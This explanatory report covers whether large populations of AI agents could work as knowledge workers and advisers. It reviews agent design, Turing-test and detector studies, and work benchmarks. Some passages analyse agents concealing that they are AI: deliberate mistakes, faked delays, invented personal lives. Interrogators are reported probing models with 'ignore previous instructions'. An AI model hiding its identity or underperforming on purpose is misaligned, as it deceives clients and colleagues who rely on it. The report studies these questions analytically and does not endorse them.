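# Could large populations of AI agents work as knowledge workers and advisers? Feasibility and conditions

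## What would it mean for AI agents to work as knowledge workers and advisers?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and a memory, so it can take many steps towards a goal without a person prompting each one. A chatbot waits for a new prompt after each answer, but an agent preparing a market report can search the web, open spreadsheets, write a draft and go back for a missing figure. Companies already use agents to write software, search for information, follow up sales leads and draft documents, and some firms have thousands of them. This raises the forecasting question of whether very many agents, working together, could do professional work and give professional advice so well that people could not tell them from human beings.

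This question combines several claims that can be true independently. For example, an agent could be excellent at keeping accounts or able to pass for a person, without being able to do both.

### How an agent works

An AI agent is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and continues it one token (about a short word) at a time. The model cannot open a file or send an email by itself, so a second program, the harness, does that. A typical case is Codex, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes as OpenAI's software agent for the user's own machine. The harness sends the user's request to the model, which returns either a reply or a tool call, a structured request to do something such as run a command. If the model returns a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the conversation history and sends the history back to the model.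 This repeats until the model returns an ordinary reply.

ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes how an agent handles a one-sentence request to fix a bug in a program's login code. The agent reads several files, runs the existing tests to see which fail, edits the code, runs the tests again, corrects a formatting error and tests once more.

Memory is difficult to manage because a model can take in only so much text at once (its context window), and the history grows with every tool call. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) treats managing context as one of the harness's functions. Anything that has to last for weeks needs a store outside the model, such as files, notes or a database. The "agent" a colleague works with is therefore the model, harness, tools and stored history together, and changing any of them changes the quality of the work. Aschenbrenner's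 *Situational Awareness* (2024) reports an early example in which GPT-4 solved about 2 per cent of a set of real software problems alone, and 14 to 23 per cent inside the harness of an agent named Devin.

An agent can also direct other agents. An orchestrator is the agent or program that splits a job, assigns the parts and combines the results. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a Research feature in which a lead agent plans the search and starts several subagents, which work in parallel. Willison, who writes about language models on his weblog, quotes the company's explanation that each subagent has its own context window, so the group can read far more than the lead agent could hold. The lead agent receives only the condensed findings. Anthropic also said the pattern works badly for jobs in which every agent needs the same context or the parts depend heavily on one another.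 Much office work is like this. "Agent population" is a looser term for many agents that run at once and share models, tools or messages, whether or not one system directs them.

### Work that a client can inspect, and advice

Knowledge work is paid work that produces information, such as analysis, code, designs, research or documents. Advisory work is giving judgements that someone else acts on, as doctors, lawyers, financial advisers and consultants do. Many jobs involve both. For example, a tax adviser prepares a client's return and also tells her whether to sell her flat this year or next.

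The difference matters for verification, which means establishing that a piece of work is correct or good enough before someone relies on it. A reviewer can recompute a tax return, run code or look up citations, though this may be slow. But suppose an adviser recommends selling a flat this year, the client sells, and two years later prices are up by a fifth. Whether the advice was bad depends on what the client had disclosed, what anyone could have known, and what would have happened had she waited, which nobody observes. A client who ignores good advice provides no evidence of its quality either. Judging an adviser by results takes many cases and a comparison with people who had other advice or none. Even an adviser with a good average record can cause harm through overreliance, which means following advice more than its accuracy warrants.

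This is a difference of degree. Some code passes every test and fails a year later, and some advice is easy to check, such as a recommended dose that a pharmacist can verify in a minute. But the difficulty of checking advice does seem to matter to buyers. *McKinsey challenges graduates to master AI tools* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Bob Sternfels, who runs the consulting firm, said it was moving away from fees for service and towards fees that depend on the effect of its work, possibly because clients who cannot check advice would rather pay for outcomes. Sternfels also said that AI models have no judgment and that people must supply it. He may be right, but he has a commercial interest in the claim because his firm sells human judgment.

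### Three ways to be indistinguishable from a human

"Indistinguishable" has at least three meanings in this debate, and people often cite evidence for one as if it supported another. An agent is indistinguishable in conversation if people who talk with it cannot tell it from a human better than chance. It is indistinguishable in output if judges who see only the finished work accept the agent's work as often as a professional's. It is indistinguishable in role if colleagues or clients cannot tell it from a human over months of ordinary dealings.

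An AI agent working as a tax adviser could pass in conversation but fail in output. A client might chat with it for ten minutes about deducting the cost of her home office, and afterwards do no better than chance at guessing whether she had been talking to a person. The tax return it then prepares might still claim an allowance that expired two years ago, and any senior reviewer would send it back.

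Suppose the developers fix that, and reviewers now accept its returns as often as a colleague's. The client may still work it out by November. The adviser answers within four seconds at any hour of the night. It asks again for the documents she sent in March. Her brother, who uses the same firm, has received the same letter with the same turns of phrase. No single message or document gave the agent away, and it has failed in role all the same. (The letter is a problem that one agent alone would not have. A population can give itself away when people compare notes.)

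The reverse case is just as possible and commercially more interesting. An agent could produce returns as good as anyone's while labelling every email "automated". It would fail in conversation and in role from the first day, but the client may not care.

Even the output sense is weaker than it sounds, because it depends on judges accepting the work. If the judges also miss the expired allowance, the agent passes even though the return is wrong.

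### Supervised and autonomous work

In supervised work, a person approves the agent's steps or reviews the result before anyone relies on it. In autonomous work, the result goes out without that check. The same agent can do either, because the harness controls what it may do without permission, but its value can differ greatly between the two. Suppose a report takes a person four hours to write, and an agent gets three in ten wrong. Writing ten reports by hand takes 40 hours. With the agent, a reviewer spends 5 hours checking the ten reports, at half an hour each, and 12 hours redoing the three bad ones, for a total of 17. The supervised agent therefore saves 23 hours if the reviewer catches all three bad reports, but it makes too many errors to send reports to clients unreviewed.

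Two measures of unsupervised ability come up often. The automation rate is the share of projects on which judges rate the agent's work at least as good as the paid professional's. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 or 80 per cent, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A 50 per cent horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes. The same model's 80 per cent horizon is shorter, and an employer would usually care more about it. Neither measure was designed to assess advice or the months of ordinary dealings that make up a role.

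### From the imitation game to the drop-in worker

The conversational sense goes back to Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He described a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. He expected that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of answering correctly after five minutes. The definition above is stricter because it requires that chance to fall to 50 per cent.

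Turing also considered the objection that an interrogator could identify the machine by giving it arithmetic problems, because it would be too accurate. He answered that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose. Passing as human can therefore conflict with working well, because deliberate mistakes are fine in the game but would be malpractice for a tax adviser.

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an early leader in AI research, proposed an "employment test" to replace the Turing test. Programs would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and progress would be measured by the fraction of those jobs that machines can perform acceptably. The test, which Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes at length, doesn't require a machine to pass for a person. Nilsson's sample list of 22 jobs includes roofer's helper and dishwasher as well as financial examiner, paralegal, and marriage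 and family counselor; perhaps a third of it is knowledge work. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) adopted Nilsson's goal as a practical one for the field, including his preference for a general system that can learn any of thousands of jobs over a special-purpose system for each.

The automation rate applies Nilsson's idea to projects instead of whole jobs. An agent could complete nine in ten of the projects a paralegal handles and still be unable to do a paralegal's job, if the job also requires knowing which partner to ask and noticing that a client has stopped replying.

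In 2024 Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described a more concrete version, a "drop-in remote worker" that joins a company, goes through onboarding like a new hire, messages colleagues on Slack and can spend weeks completing a project on its own. He thought the chatbots of the time knew nothing about the particular firm, could not use a computer as a person does, and could not keep a long piece of work on course. He estimated that a person thinking at about 100 tokens a minute would use 240,000 tokens in a 40-hour week, whereas the models of 2024 could use only hundreds coherently, a few minutes' worth.

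He argued that this kind of agent would matter because it would be easy to integrate. Companies have to rebuild their procedures around weaker tools, while a drop-in worker would fit the procedures they already have for staff. That is a reason for an agent to use the same channels as a human colleague, but not a reason to hide that it is an AI. Bloomberg Law's *Meet the New AI Coworker Who Won’t Stop Snitching to Your Boss* (2026) reports on one such product, Junior, which the startup Kuse AI sells openly as an AI employee. One Monday at 5:47 a.m., Junior messaged a team about three sales proposals that nobody had followed up. Sending reminders is much less demanding than working independently for weeks.

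### What is one agent?

In January 2026 Sternfels said at the Consumer Electronics Show that McKinsey's workforce included 25,000 AI agents alongside 40,000 people, according to SightsIn Plus' *McKinsey Workforce* (2026). In an interview for HBR IdeaCast's *Where McKinsey—and Consulting—Go From Here* (2026), released on 6 January, he gave a figure of about 20,000, up from 3,000 eighteen months earlier. The extra 5,000 may be growth since the recording, or the firm may count agents in more than one way. Angelo reports the interview figure without defining an agent, which makes it hard to interpret.

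The 25,000 figure could be a count of programs, each with its own set of instructions, tools and permissions. If so, people at McKinsey have set up 25,000 of them, much as they might have set up spreadsheets, but we can't tell from the count how many anyone uses.

The size of an agent population could mean the number of running copies. That number can change quickly, because one program can run in a thousand copies on Monday and in none on Sunday. Individual copies are also hard to count. Vaughan (2026), in *How the Codex CLI Agentic Loop Works in Detail*, explains that Codex saves each conversation as a thread, which a user can resume later, archive, or fork into two. It isn't obvious whether a forked thread is one agent or two.

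The number of agents could also mean the number of roles. Aussiedlerbote's *This company wants to onboard AI employees* describes an organisation chart that Lattice, which sells software for managing staff, once used to illustrate its plans. On the chart, "Piper AI", a sales development representative, reported to a manager and had a full employee record, including a field for its legal name. One query to Anthropic's Research feature might involve one role, two or three programs and half a dozen running copies within a few minutes.

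Which count to use depends on the purpose. The number of running copies drives the computing bill. The number of distinct models matters more for reliability, because agents running on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, known as correlated errors, and asking more of them adds little. If 25,000 agents ran on three models, their agreement would be much weaker evidence than agreement among 25,000 people. None of the three counts is much good for comparing agents with a human workforce, and hours of skilled work that agents completed and clients accepted would be a better measure. The McKinsey figure is decent evidence that a large advisory firm now talks about agents as staff, but it is close to useless as a measure of how much labour they supply.

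### The conditions

The full forecast will come true only if seven conditions hold. The first is capability, meaning that a single agent can do the work, or give the advice, to a professional standard. The second is coordination, because many agents have to achieve more together than one does alone. Some work needs little coordination. Many agents could prepare ten thousand simple tax returns without any contact with each other, but a merger would require a great deal. The third is cost, which has to include the hours that people spend checking the work. The fourth is verification, because someone must be able to tell good work from bad as fast as agents produce it.

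The other three conditions concern everyone who deals with the agents. The fifth is trust, which means that people rely on an agent about as much as its accuracy warrants. Relying on it too much and refusing to rely on it at all both count as failures. The sixth is identity, which means that others can establish which agent they are dealing with and who its principal is, that is, the person or organisation it acts for. The usual proposal is an agent credential, a checkable record of which agent this is, whom it acts for and what it may do. The seventh is responsibility, which means that somebody has to answer for the work when it is wrong and put it right.

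To be useful, AI agents must always be capable of the work and affordable, and someone or something must be able to check their output. They need to coordinate only when a job is too big for one agent. Trust, identity and responsibility are easy to arrange when an agent drafts for an employee who knows how it usually behaves and signs off on the result, but hard when the agent advises strangers or negotiates with another company's agents.

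Passing as human requires a different set of conditions. In a short conversation, an agent needs only a narrow range of abilities and no verification. To pass in a role for months, it would need most of a professional's ability, along with several things that are of no use to clients, such as human delays, plausible mistakes and a life outside work to talk about. It also could not meet the sixth condition, because a credential that names the agent and its principal would reveal that it is an AI, however good its work is.

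## Can people tell an AI agent from a human colleague?

People mostly can't tell a well-prompted language model from a person in a few minutes of typed conversation. They probably can over months of working together, but the evidence for that is indirect, because the longest test below lasted 100 minutes.

### Typed conversation

Jones and Bergen ran the best-known experiment, reported in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), which was first released in 2025 and has since passed peer review. An interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a program at the same time on a split screen, and after at most five minutes had to say which was the person. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. They played 1,023 games, and a typical conversation had eight messages.

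Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human over the real person in 73 per cent of games, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 in 56 per cent. Random guessing would have given 50 per cent. Both models had a persona prompt, which told them to write like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. When the prompt only explained the game and gave some background, such as recent news, the shares fell to 36 per cent for GPT-4.5 and 38 per cent for LLaMa-3.1. Interrogators picked ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 23 per cent of games, so they were not simply guessing.

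Jones and Bergen chose the persona after trying five prompts and seven models, so the 73 per cent is the result for a model using the most convincing persona they found. An agent that a company sets up to process invoices, without trying to hide that it is an AI, is closer to the model that scored 36 per cent.

Jones and Bergen explain that a program could be judged human more often than real people because interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines write, and some real people fit that idea badly. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old too.

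Jones and Bergen repeated their five-minute test with 15-minute games and 205 new participants. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Interrogators judged GPT-5, rather than the person, to be the human in 59 per cent of games, and LLaMa-3.1 in 56 per cent, although they had nearly three times as many messages to judge from as before.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finland, because models are trained on much less Finnish than English text and because everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. They had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own persona prompt, and then 36 people each questioned the model and another participant. Seventeen judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The games took 30 to 100 minutes, but each judge asked only about five questions in all and was also answering somebody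 else's questions on the same screen, so the test was much easier than its length suggests. With 33 firm verdicts, the true success rate could be anywhere from roughly 35 to 70 per cent.

Both experiments suggest that people look for the wrong things. The Finnish judges often took colloquial language as a sign of a human author, and when they relied on linguistic cues they were wrong more often than right. The American interrogators did badly when they asked about the weather or human experiences, which models' training text covers extensively. They did best when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. Age, knowledge of language models and frequent use of chatbots made no consistent difference to accuracy.

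Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study with more kinds of task, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*. It comprised 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges, and the tasks included conversation, describing pictures, associating words and estimating colours. They concluded that the gap between humans and AI is narrowing, which is more cautious than saying it has closed.

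### A therapist's written reply

Hatch, Goodman and colleagues (2025), in *When ELIZA meets therapists*, tested a task closer to professional work. They wrote 18 short descriptions of couples' problems and asked 13 experts, most of them clinical psychologists, to reply as they would in therapy. ChatGPT 4.0 replied to the same descriptions. The experts voted for the best human replies, and the research team picked the best of ChatGPT's. Then a representative sample of 830 people in the United States read one reply to each description and guessed who had written it.

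The readers recognised the therapists' replies 56.1 per cent of the time and ChatGPT's 51.2 per cent of the time. They could barely tell the two apart, since they also attributed 49 per cent of ChatGPT's replies to a human. Accuracy varied widely, with 75 per cent of readers spotting ChatGPT's reply to one description and only 34 per cent to another. ChatGPT's replies were almost twice as long as the therapists', but readers don't seem to have treated length as much of a clue.

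This is decent evidence that lay readers can't identify the author of a single reply. It is weaker evidence on whether ChatGPT could pass as a therapist, since a client comes back the next week and expects the therapist to remember her sister's name. The judges also weren't experienced supervisors, as they would be in a real test of professional output.

### Voices and faces

Most colleagues also speak to each other, and AI agents are less convincing as humans in speech. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested speech-to-speech systems, which listen to a person and answer aloud. Listeners classified about 73 per cent of recorded dialogues correctly, and about 84 per cent of those between a human and a machine. Nine AI models that judged the same dialogues averaged 45 per cent, too low to be useful for detection.

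The sound of a human voice is apparently easier to imitate than human conversation. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) tested clones, or synthetic copies of particular people's voices. The clones sounded realistic, but listeners did not judge them to be real more often than actual human voices. Earlier work had found that effect with faces, where people took some AI-generated images for real more readily than photographs of actual people. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* reached the conclusion in its title by playing listeners two voices in a row and asking whether they belonged to the same person. The weakness of the talking systems may therefore be less in how they sound than in how they converse, such as their timing or how they handle interruptions. This is a guess, because the studies used different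 systems and different listeners.

*Avatar V* (2026) introduces a system that generates video of a talking person, and tests it by showing annotators a generated clip beside a real recording of the same person. It reports that they picked the real one 77.8 per cent of the time, and that in 61.1 per cent of cases at least one of three annotators chose the fake. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because three people who each err 22 per cent of the time, independently, would produce at least one error in 53 per cent of cases. The test also used finished recordings, whereas an avatar in a live meeting would have to react when someone talks over it or asks it to hold a document up to the camera.

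### What colleagues can draw on

The best evidence on how much a shared history helps people tell an AI agent from a human colleague comes from a variant of the Turing test in which a machine imitates a particular person. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system from ten years of one author's private messages. That author's friends and colleagues tried to tell the two apart in chats of up to ten minutes. They chose the real author over the system in 13 of 20 rounds. In 10 other rounds, they chose between the system and a friend who was also pretending to be the author, and they picked the system in 7.

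Neither result differs significantly from chance, but the samples are too small to show much. Thirteen out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate of about 41 to 85 per cent. The game also kept friends from asking about shared memories, their best way to spot an imitation. Players had to discuss a set topic, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, because a question about last year's birthday present would have ended the round at once. Wellyanto and colleagues cite another test, in which acquaintances and strangers rated imitations of a volunteer based on his or her private messages. The imitations failed with acquaintances and did far better with strangers.

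An agent that joins a firm as a new hire has an easier start because nobody there knows it yet. But it builds up a history from the first day and has to stay consistent with it. Jones and Bergen's results suggest that common ground helps people spot an AI. Their undergraduate participants could ask about campus slang and places to eat lunch, and they were more accurate than the Prolific workers against every program. They still picked GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human over a fellow student in 69 per cent of games.

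Colleagues can also check things outside the conversation. Someone who claims to have worked at a bank in Leeds has former colleagues there, and someone who claims to run marathons should appear in the results. An invitation to lunch is a harder test than any question in these experiments. A remote worker can decline it with a good excuse, but will need another one in the spring. (How a person might prove that they are human is a separate problem, which a later section takes up.)

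An agent can disguise its speed and working hours, but doing so makes it less useful. Jones and Bergen delayed each program's messages according to their length, which had no drawback in a five-minute game. At work, an agent that holds back a finished report for four hours and sends nothing at night loses much of the advantage that made it worth employing.

### The arithmetic of long exposure

Small risks add up over many exchanges. Suppose that each exchange between an agent and a colleague has a 1 per cent chance of giving the agent away. It gets through one exchange with probability 0.99 and through *n* exchanges with probability 0.99^*n*, so the chance that the colleague has found out by then is

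1 − 0.99^*n*

If each exchange carries a 1 per cent chance of exposing the agent, the chance of exposure over 500 exchanges (two every working day for a year) is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99 per cent. The chance passes 50 per cent after 69 exchanges. To have a 95 per cent chance of lasting the year, the agent would need a risk of about 1 in 10,000 per exchange. Even at that risk, if it had 500 exchanges with each of ten colleagues and any of them would tell the others, the chance of exposure within the year would be about 40 per cent.

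The 1 per cent risk per exchange is an assumption, and the existing experiments are too short to test it. In the 15-minute games, each conversation had about 11 exchanges, so a 1 per cent risk would expose the model in about a tenth of games. If interrogators guessed in the rest, their accuracy would rise from 50 to 55 per cent. About 150 games per model are too few to distinguish that increase reliably from luck. A model can therefore pass every test so far and still give itself away within months.

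The formula also assumes that the exchanges are independent, so that surviving one doesn't affect the risk in the next. This is certainly false, and the formula can overestimate or underestimate detection as a result. Suppose one colleague in five recognises the phrases a model overuses and has a 5 per cent chance of detecting the agent in each exchange, while the other four never notice anything. The average risk is still 1 per cent, but after 500 exchanges only a fifth of the colleagues know. Suspicion also accumulates, which can make the formula underestimate detection. A colleague may ignore two odd messages and start to pay attention at the third, and the risk per exchange is much higher from then on.

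Detection probably depends most on whether people are looking for an AI. Every interrogator in a Turing test knows that one of the witnesses is a machine, whereas someone at work will usually attribute an odd message to haste, a bad mood or a second language. If this lack of suspicion cuts the risk of exposure to 0.1 per cent per exchange, the chance of exposure over 500 exchanges falls to 39 per cent. A colleague who does become suspicious can test for an AI, for example by sending a message that tells the recipient to ignore all previous instructions. The overall chance of exposure therefore depends a good deal on what first makes someone suspicious, which none of the experiments covered here measured.

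Longer single conversations don't seem to make AI agents much easier to detect. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) asked people to tell real online group discussions from generated ones and found no significant overall effect of length. But a longer transcript is a poor substitute for a year of contact, because it doesn't include broken promises, forgotten agreements or a second person to compare notes with.

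### Software that detects AI text

A suspicious employer could also use software. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether programs could identify which conversation in a pair was with a human, using 557 pairs from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. GPTZero, a commercial detector, was right 89 per cent of the time. The language models Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were right 78 and 76 per cent of the time, and the original human interrogators were right 55 per cent of the time.

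Office workers rarely get to compare a human and a machine side by side, so GPTZero's 77 per cent accuracy on single conversations is the more relevant result. If it misclassifies people and agents at the same rate, a firm that runs it on conversations with 100 outside contacts, 5 of whom are agents, will flag about 4 of the agents and about 22 of the people. If the firm acts on those flags, it will accuse five or six people for every agent it catches.

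More text from each contact would make detection more accurate. If a detector that is right 77 per cent of the time classifies 11 conversations with the same contact and the majority result is used, it will be right about 98 per cent of the time if its errors are independent. They won't be entirely independent, because the detector will repeatedly flag a person whose ordinary prose resembles a model's.

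Persona prompts fool people and language models far more than they fool GPTZero. With the persona in place, Claude Opus 4.6's success rate fell from 96 to 59 per cent and the human interrogators' from 69 to 40, while GPTZero's held steady. Hager and colleagues explain that GPTZero detects statistical patterns typical of popular language models, which slang doesn't remove. But GPTZero did little better than chance on ELIZA, which lacks those patterns, although both language models recognised ELIZA every time.

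These figures may overstate how well the detectors work. The best detectors are newer than the models they had to detect, and may have been trained on those models' output. The transcripts also come from people who were trying to expose a machine, so they may contain more clues than ordinary business messages do.

### Does passing show competence?

One objection to all these tests is that deceiving a judge is a different skill from doing a job, and Jones and Bergen's data support it. GPT-4o without a persona scored 21 per cent and ELIZA scored 23 per cent, although GPT-4o can write a working program and ELIZA can only rearrange what its user types. GPT-4.5 doubled its score when given a paragraph about slang and shyness that contained nothing about any profession. Only 12 per cent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, and not knowing something was one of the better clues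 that a witness was human.

Jones and Bergen reply that simple tricks can't fully explain a model's success, because the model has to seem more human than a real person answering at the same time. Segersven and Henttonen go further and argue that talking like a member of a community normally takes years of taking part in it, so a convincing imitation is a kind of expertise. They also mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model used the slang and facts correctly but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or training.

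The reply is right about social competence, which is useful to an agent that deals with clients. But it doesn't establish professional competence, because the judges mostly weren't checking for it. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, an AI research centre at Cambridge, describes a recent article in *Science* that objects to using the Turing test as a yardstick. The article argues that the test's focus on human-like intelligence still shapes discussion of advanced AI, years after researchers largely dropped the test as a formal benchmark.

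Some work, though, consists mostly of short conversations. Jones and Bergen suggest that current models could already take over, without anyone noticing, the parts of a role that consist of brief exchanges. That would cover a receptionist who rearranges appointments by text message, but not an accountant.

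## Can one agent do a knowledge worker's job from start to finish?

An AI agent can now finish about two in five freelance projects to a standard a client would accept, if it is given a complete brief and all the files. Nobody has yet shown an agent doing a whole job, which also involves finding out what people want, dealing with colleagues and keeping work on track for months.

### The Remote Labor Index

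The two-in-five figure comes from the Remote Labor Index, a test built by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI. To collect the projects, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025, *Remote Labor Index*) started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, and dropped those that didn't suit a standard test. They then paid 358 experienced freelancers for samples of past work, added some projects from elsewhere, and removed the unsuitable ones. That left 240 projects, including 3D product models, floor plans, animated advertisements, music and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The average was 29 hours because a few projects took over 100.

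The agent receives the brief and the input files and must produce the finished work without further help. Human judges then compare its files with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. They rate it as worse than the professional's, as good, or better, and a rating of as good or better counts towards the automation rate. Mazeika and colleagues chose an overall verdict because a design can meet every item on a checklist and still look amateurish.

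Judges reportedly agreed with each other more than 94 per cent of the time, but almost every piece of work failed at that stage. Two judges who each passed a random 3 per cent of projects would also agree about 94 per cent of the time, so the figure is weak evidence that the judging is reliable. This limitation matters more now that many results are close calls.

When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5 per cent, or 6 of 240 projects. By July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3 per cent. On the leaderboard of 10 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had 41.3 per cent, or 99 projects. With 240 projects, chance could move that last figure by about six percentage points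 either way, much less than the rise.

Better models don't account for all of the rise. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, note that the first agents had only one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By July, agents had up to 24 hours and a desktop with more than 30 professional applications. A second agent also criticised each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the agent that had produced it then revised it. An employer would still care about the combined result of better models and these other changes.

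### The projects that fail, and the work the test leaves out

In July, the Center for AI Safety showed three of Fable 5's projects in detail and judged that a client would reject all three. One brief asked for a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, along with realistic pictures of it. Fable 5's ring looked far better than earlier agents' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was malformed.

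The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to see whether software could replace its human judges. The automated judge passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human judges passed 6.3 per cent. But it ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could still be useful for tracking progress.

Many of the failures involve graphical software, which agents operate badly. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, notes in a discussion of its methods that the tasks agents can manage are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research, partly because models perceive screens poorly. In July, agents also still could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music and playtesting a game in real time, but they finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

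The length of a project is a poor guide to whether an agent can do it. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less successful on Remote Labor Index projects that had taken professionals longer. METR mentions a similar finding by OpenAI on SWE-Lancer, a test made from paid programming jobs, where a job's price didn't predict whether a model would succeed.

The test excludes projects that require contact with other people, physical work or back-end programming, as well as those whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. The included projects are also tidier than they were for the freelancers, because the freelancers supplied the briefs and files after finishing the work. If a client had first asked for "something modern" and explained what she meant only after seeing two drafts, the agent would not have to go through that exchange. And since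 half the projects took under 12 hours, a high score doesn't show whether an agent could keep a six-month project on course.

### Office tasks with a clear brief

Two other tests are closer to office work. GDPval, from OpenAI, has tasks from 44 occupations in the industries that contribute most to the American economy. One task is to prepare a medical equipment manufacturer's price quotation using an attached spreadsheet of prices. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. In one of its tasks, the agent must determine whether a data breach exposed personal data under European privacy law, working from a folder that also holds documents about an unrelated client.

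| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 real freelance projects, mostly visual or audio | 1,320 tasks written by experts, mostly research and writing | 480 tasks written by experts in three professions |
| Average time for a professional | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Material for the agent | Only what the task needs | Only what the task needs | Much more than the task needs |
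| Judge | People, who compare it with a professional's work | Experts, who compare it with a professional's work | A language model with a list of required facts |
| Best score | 41.3% (November 2026) | 74% (February 2026) | 30% (February 2026) |

The scores for GDPval and APEX-Agents come from Brand and Burnham, and newer models have probably raised both. On GDPval, experts preferred the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro to the professional's in 60 per cent of cases, preferred the professional's in about a quarter, and called 14 per cent a tie. On this kind of task, agents' output is at least close to indistinguishable from that of professionals.

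APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks of the three but was much harder than GDPval for agents in February. The cluttered folders are one likely reason. Another is that the task writers used language models to make the tasks harder, so the sample may be harder than a banker's ordinary work. The tests are also scored differently, so a 30 on one doesn't mean less ability than a 74 on another.

Brand and Burnham argue that even a perfect score on all three would not show that agents can replace professionals. Each task has one fixed prompt and one set of results. The agent never has to ask what the client wants, respond to comments, or take account of a company policy that nobody mentioned. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) adds that real tasks often depend on other tasks, that goals change during a project, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the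 work was good.

This seems right for employees, and less so for freelancers, who often work from a brief. Agents could still have large effects on employment. Suppose self-contained tasks fill 60 per cent of a consultant's week and agents take over all of them. The remaining work of five consultants would occupy two people, plus the time needed to write briefs and check results. Brand and Burnham expect something like this, with professionals spending less time on execution and more on planning, delegation and checking, as programmers already do.

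### METR's time horizons

METR takes a different approach and asks how long a task can be before an agent usually fails. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, runs the agent on the tasks, and fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 1 for short tasks to near 0 for long ones. One way to write such a curve is

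P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*T*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, P(*t*) is the agent's chance of success, *T* is the 50 per cent time horizon, and *b* controls how steeply success falls. Setting P to 0.8 gives an 80 per cent horizon of *T* × 4^(−1/*b*), which is a quarter of *T* if *b* is 1 and can be much smaller if the curve is flatter.

METR's estimates became very uncertain in early 2026 because agents were solving some of its hardest tasks. Lee reports that METR gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the test version METR introduced that January took a person 8 hours or longer.

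In METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. They estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which means it grows roughly tenfold in a year.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis and allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But if the estimated human times were all too high or all too low by about as much as individual people differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would affect every model equally, so it would not change the doubling time.

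Agents did worse on METR's new tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

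A likely cause is the way developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well when a program can check the answer immediately, as in mathematics and much of coding. It is hard to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take a year to find out whether the choice was good, and even then the answer may be unclear.

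METR's older tasks leave out other parts of real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR had acknowledged, including that software scores every answer, no other agents take part, and few tasks carry a penalty for mistakes. Companies have started to publish success rates from real work, and those are rising too, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

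### Agents in real research work

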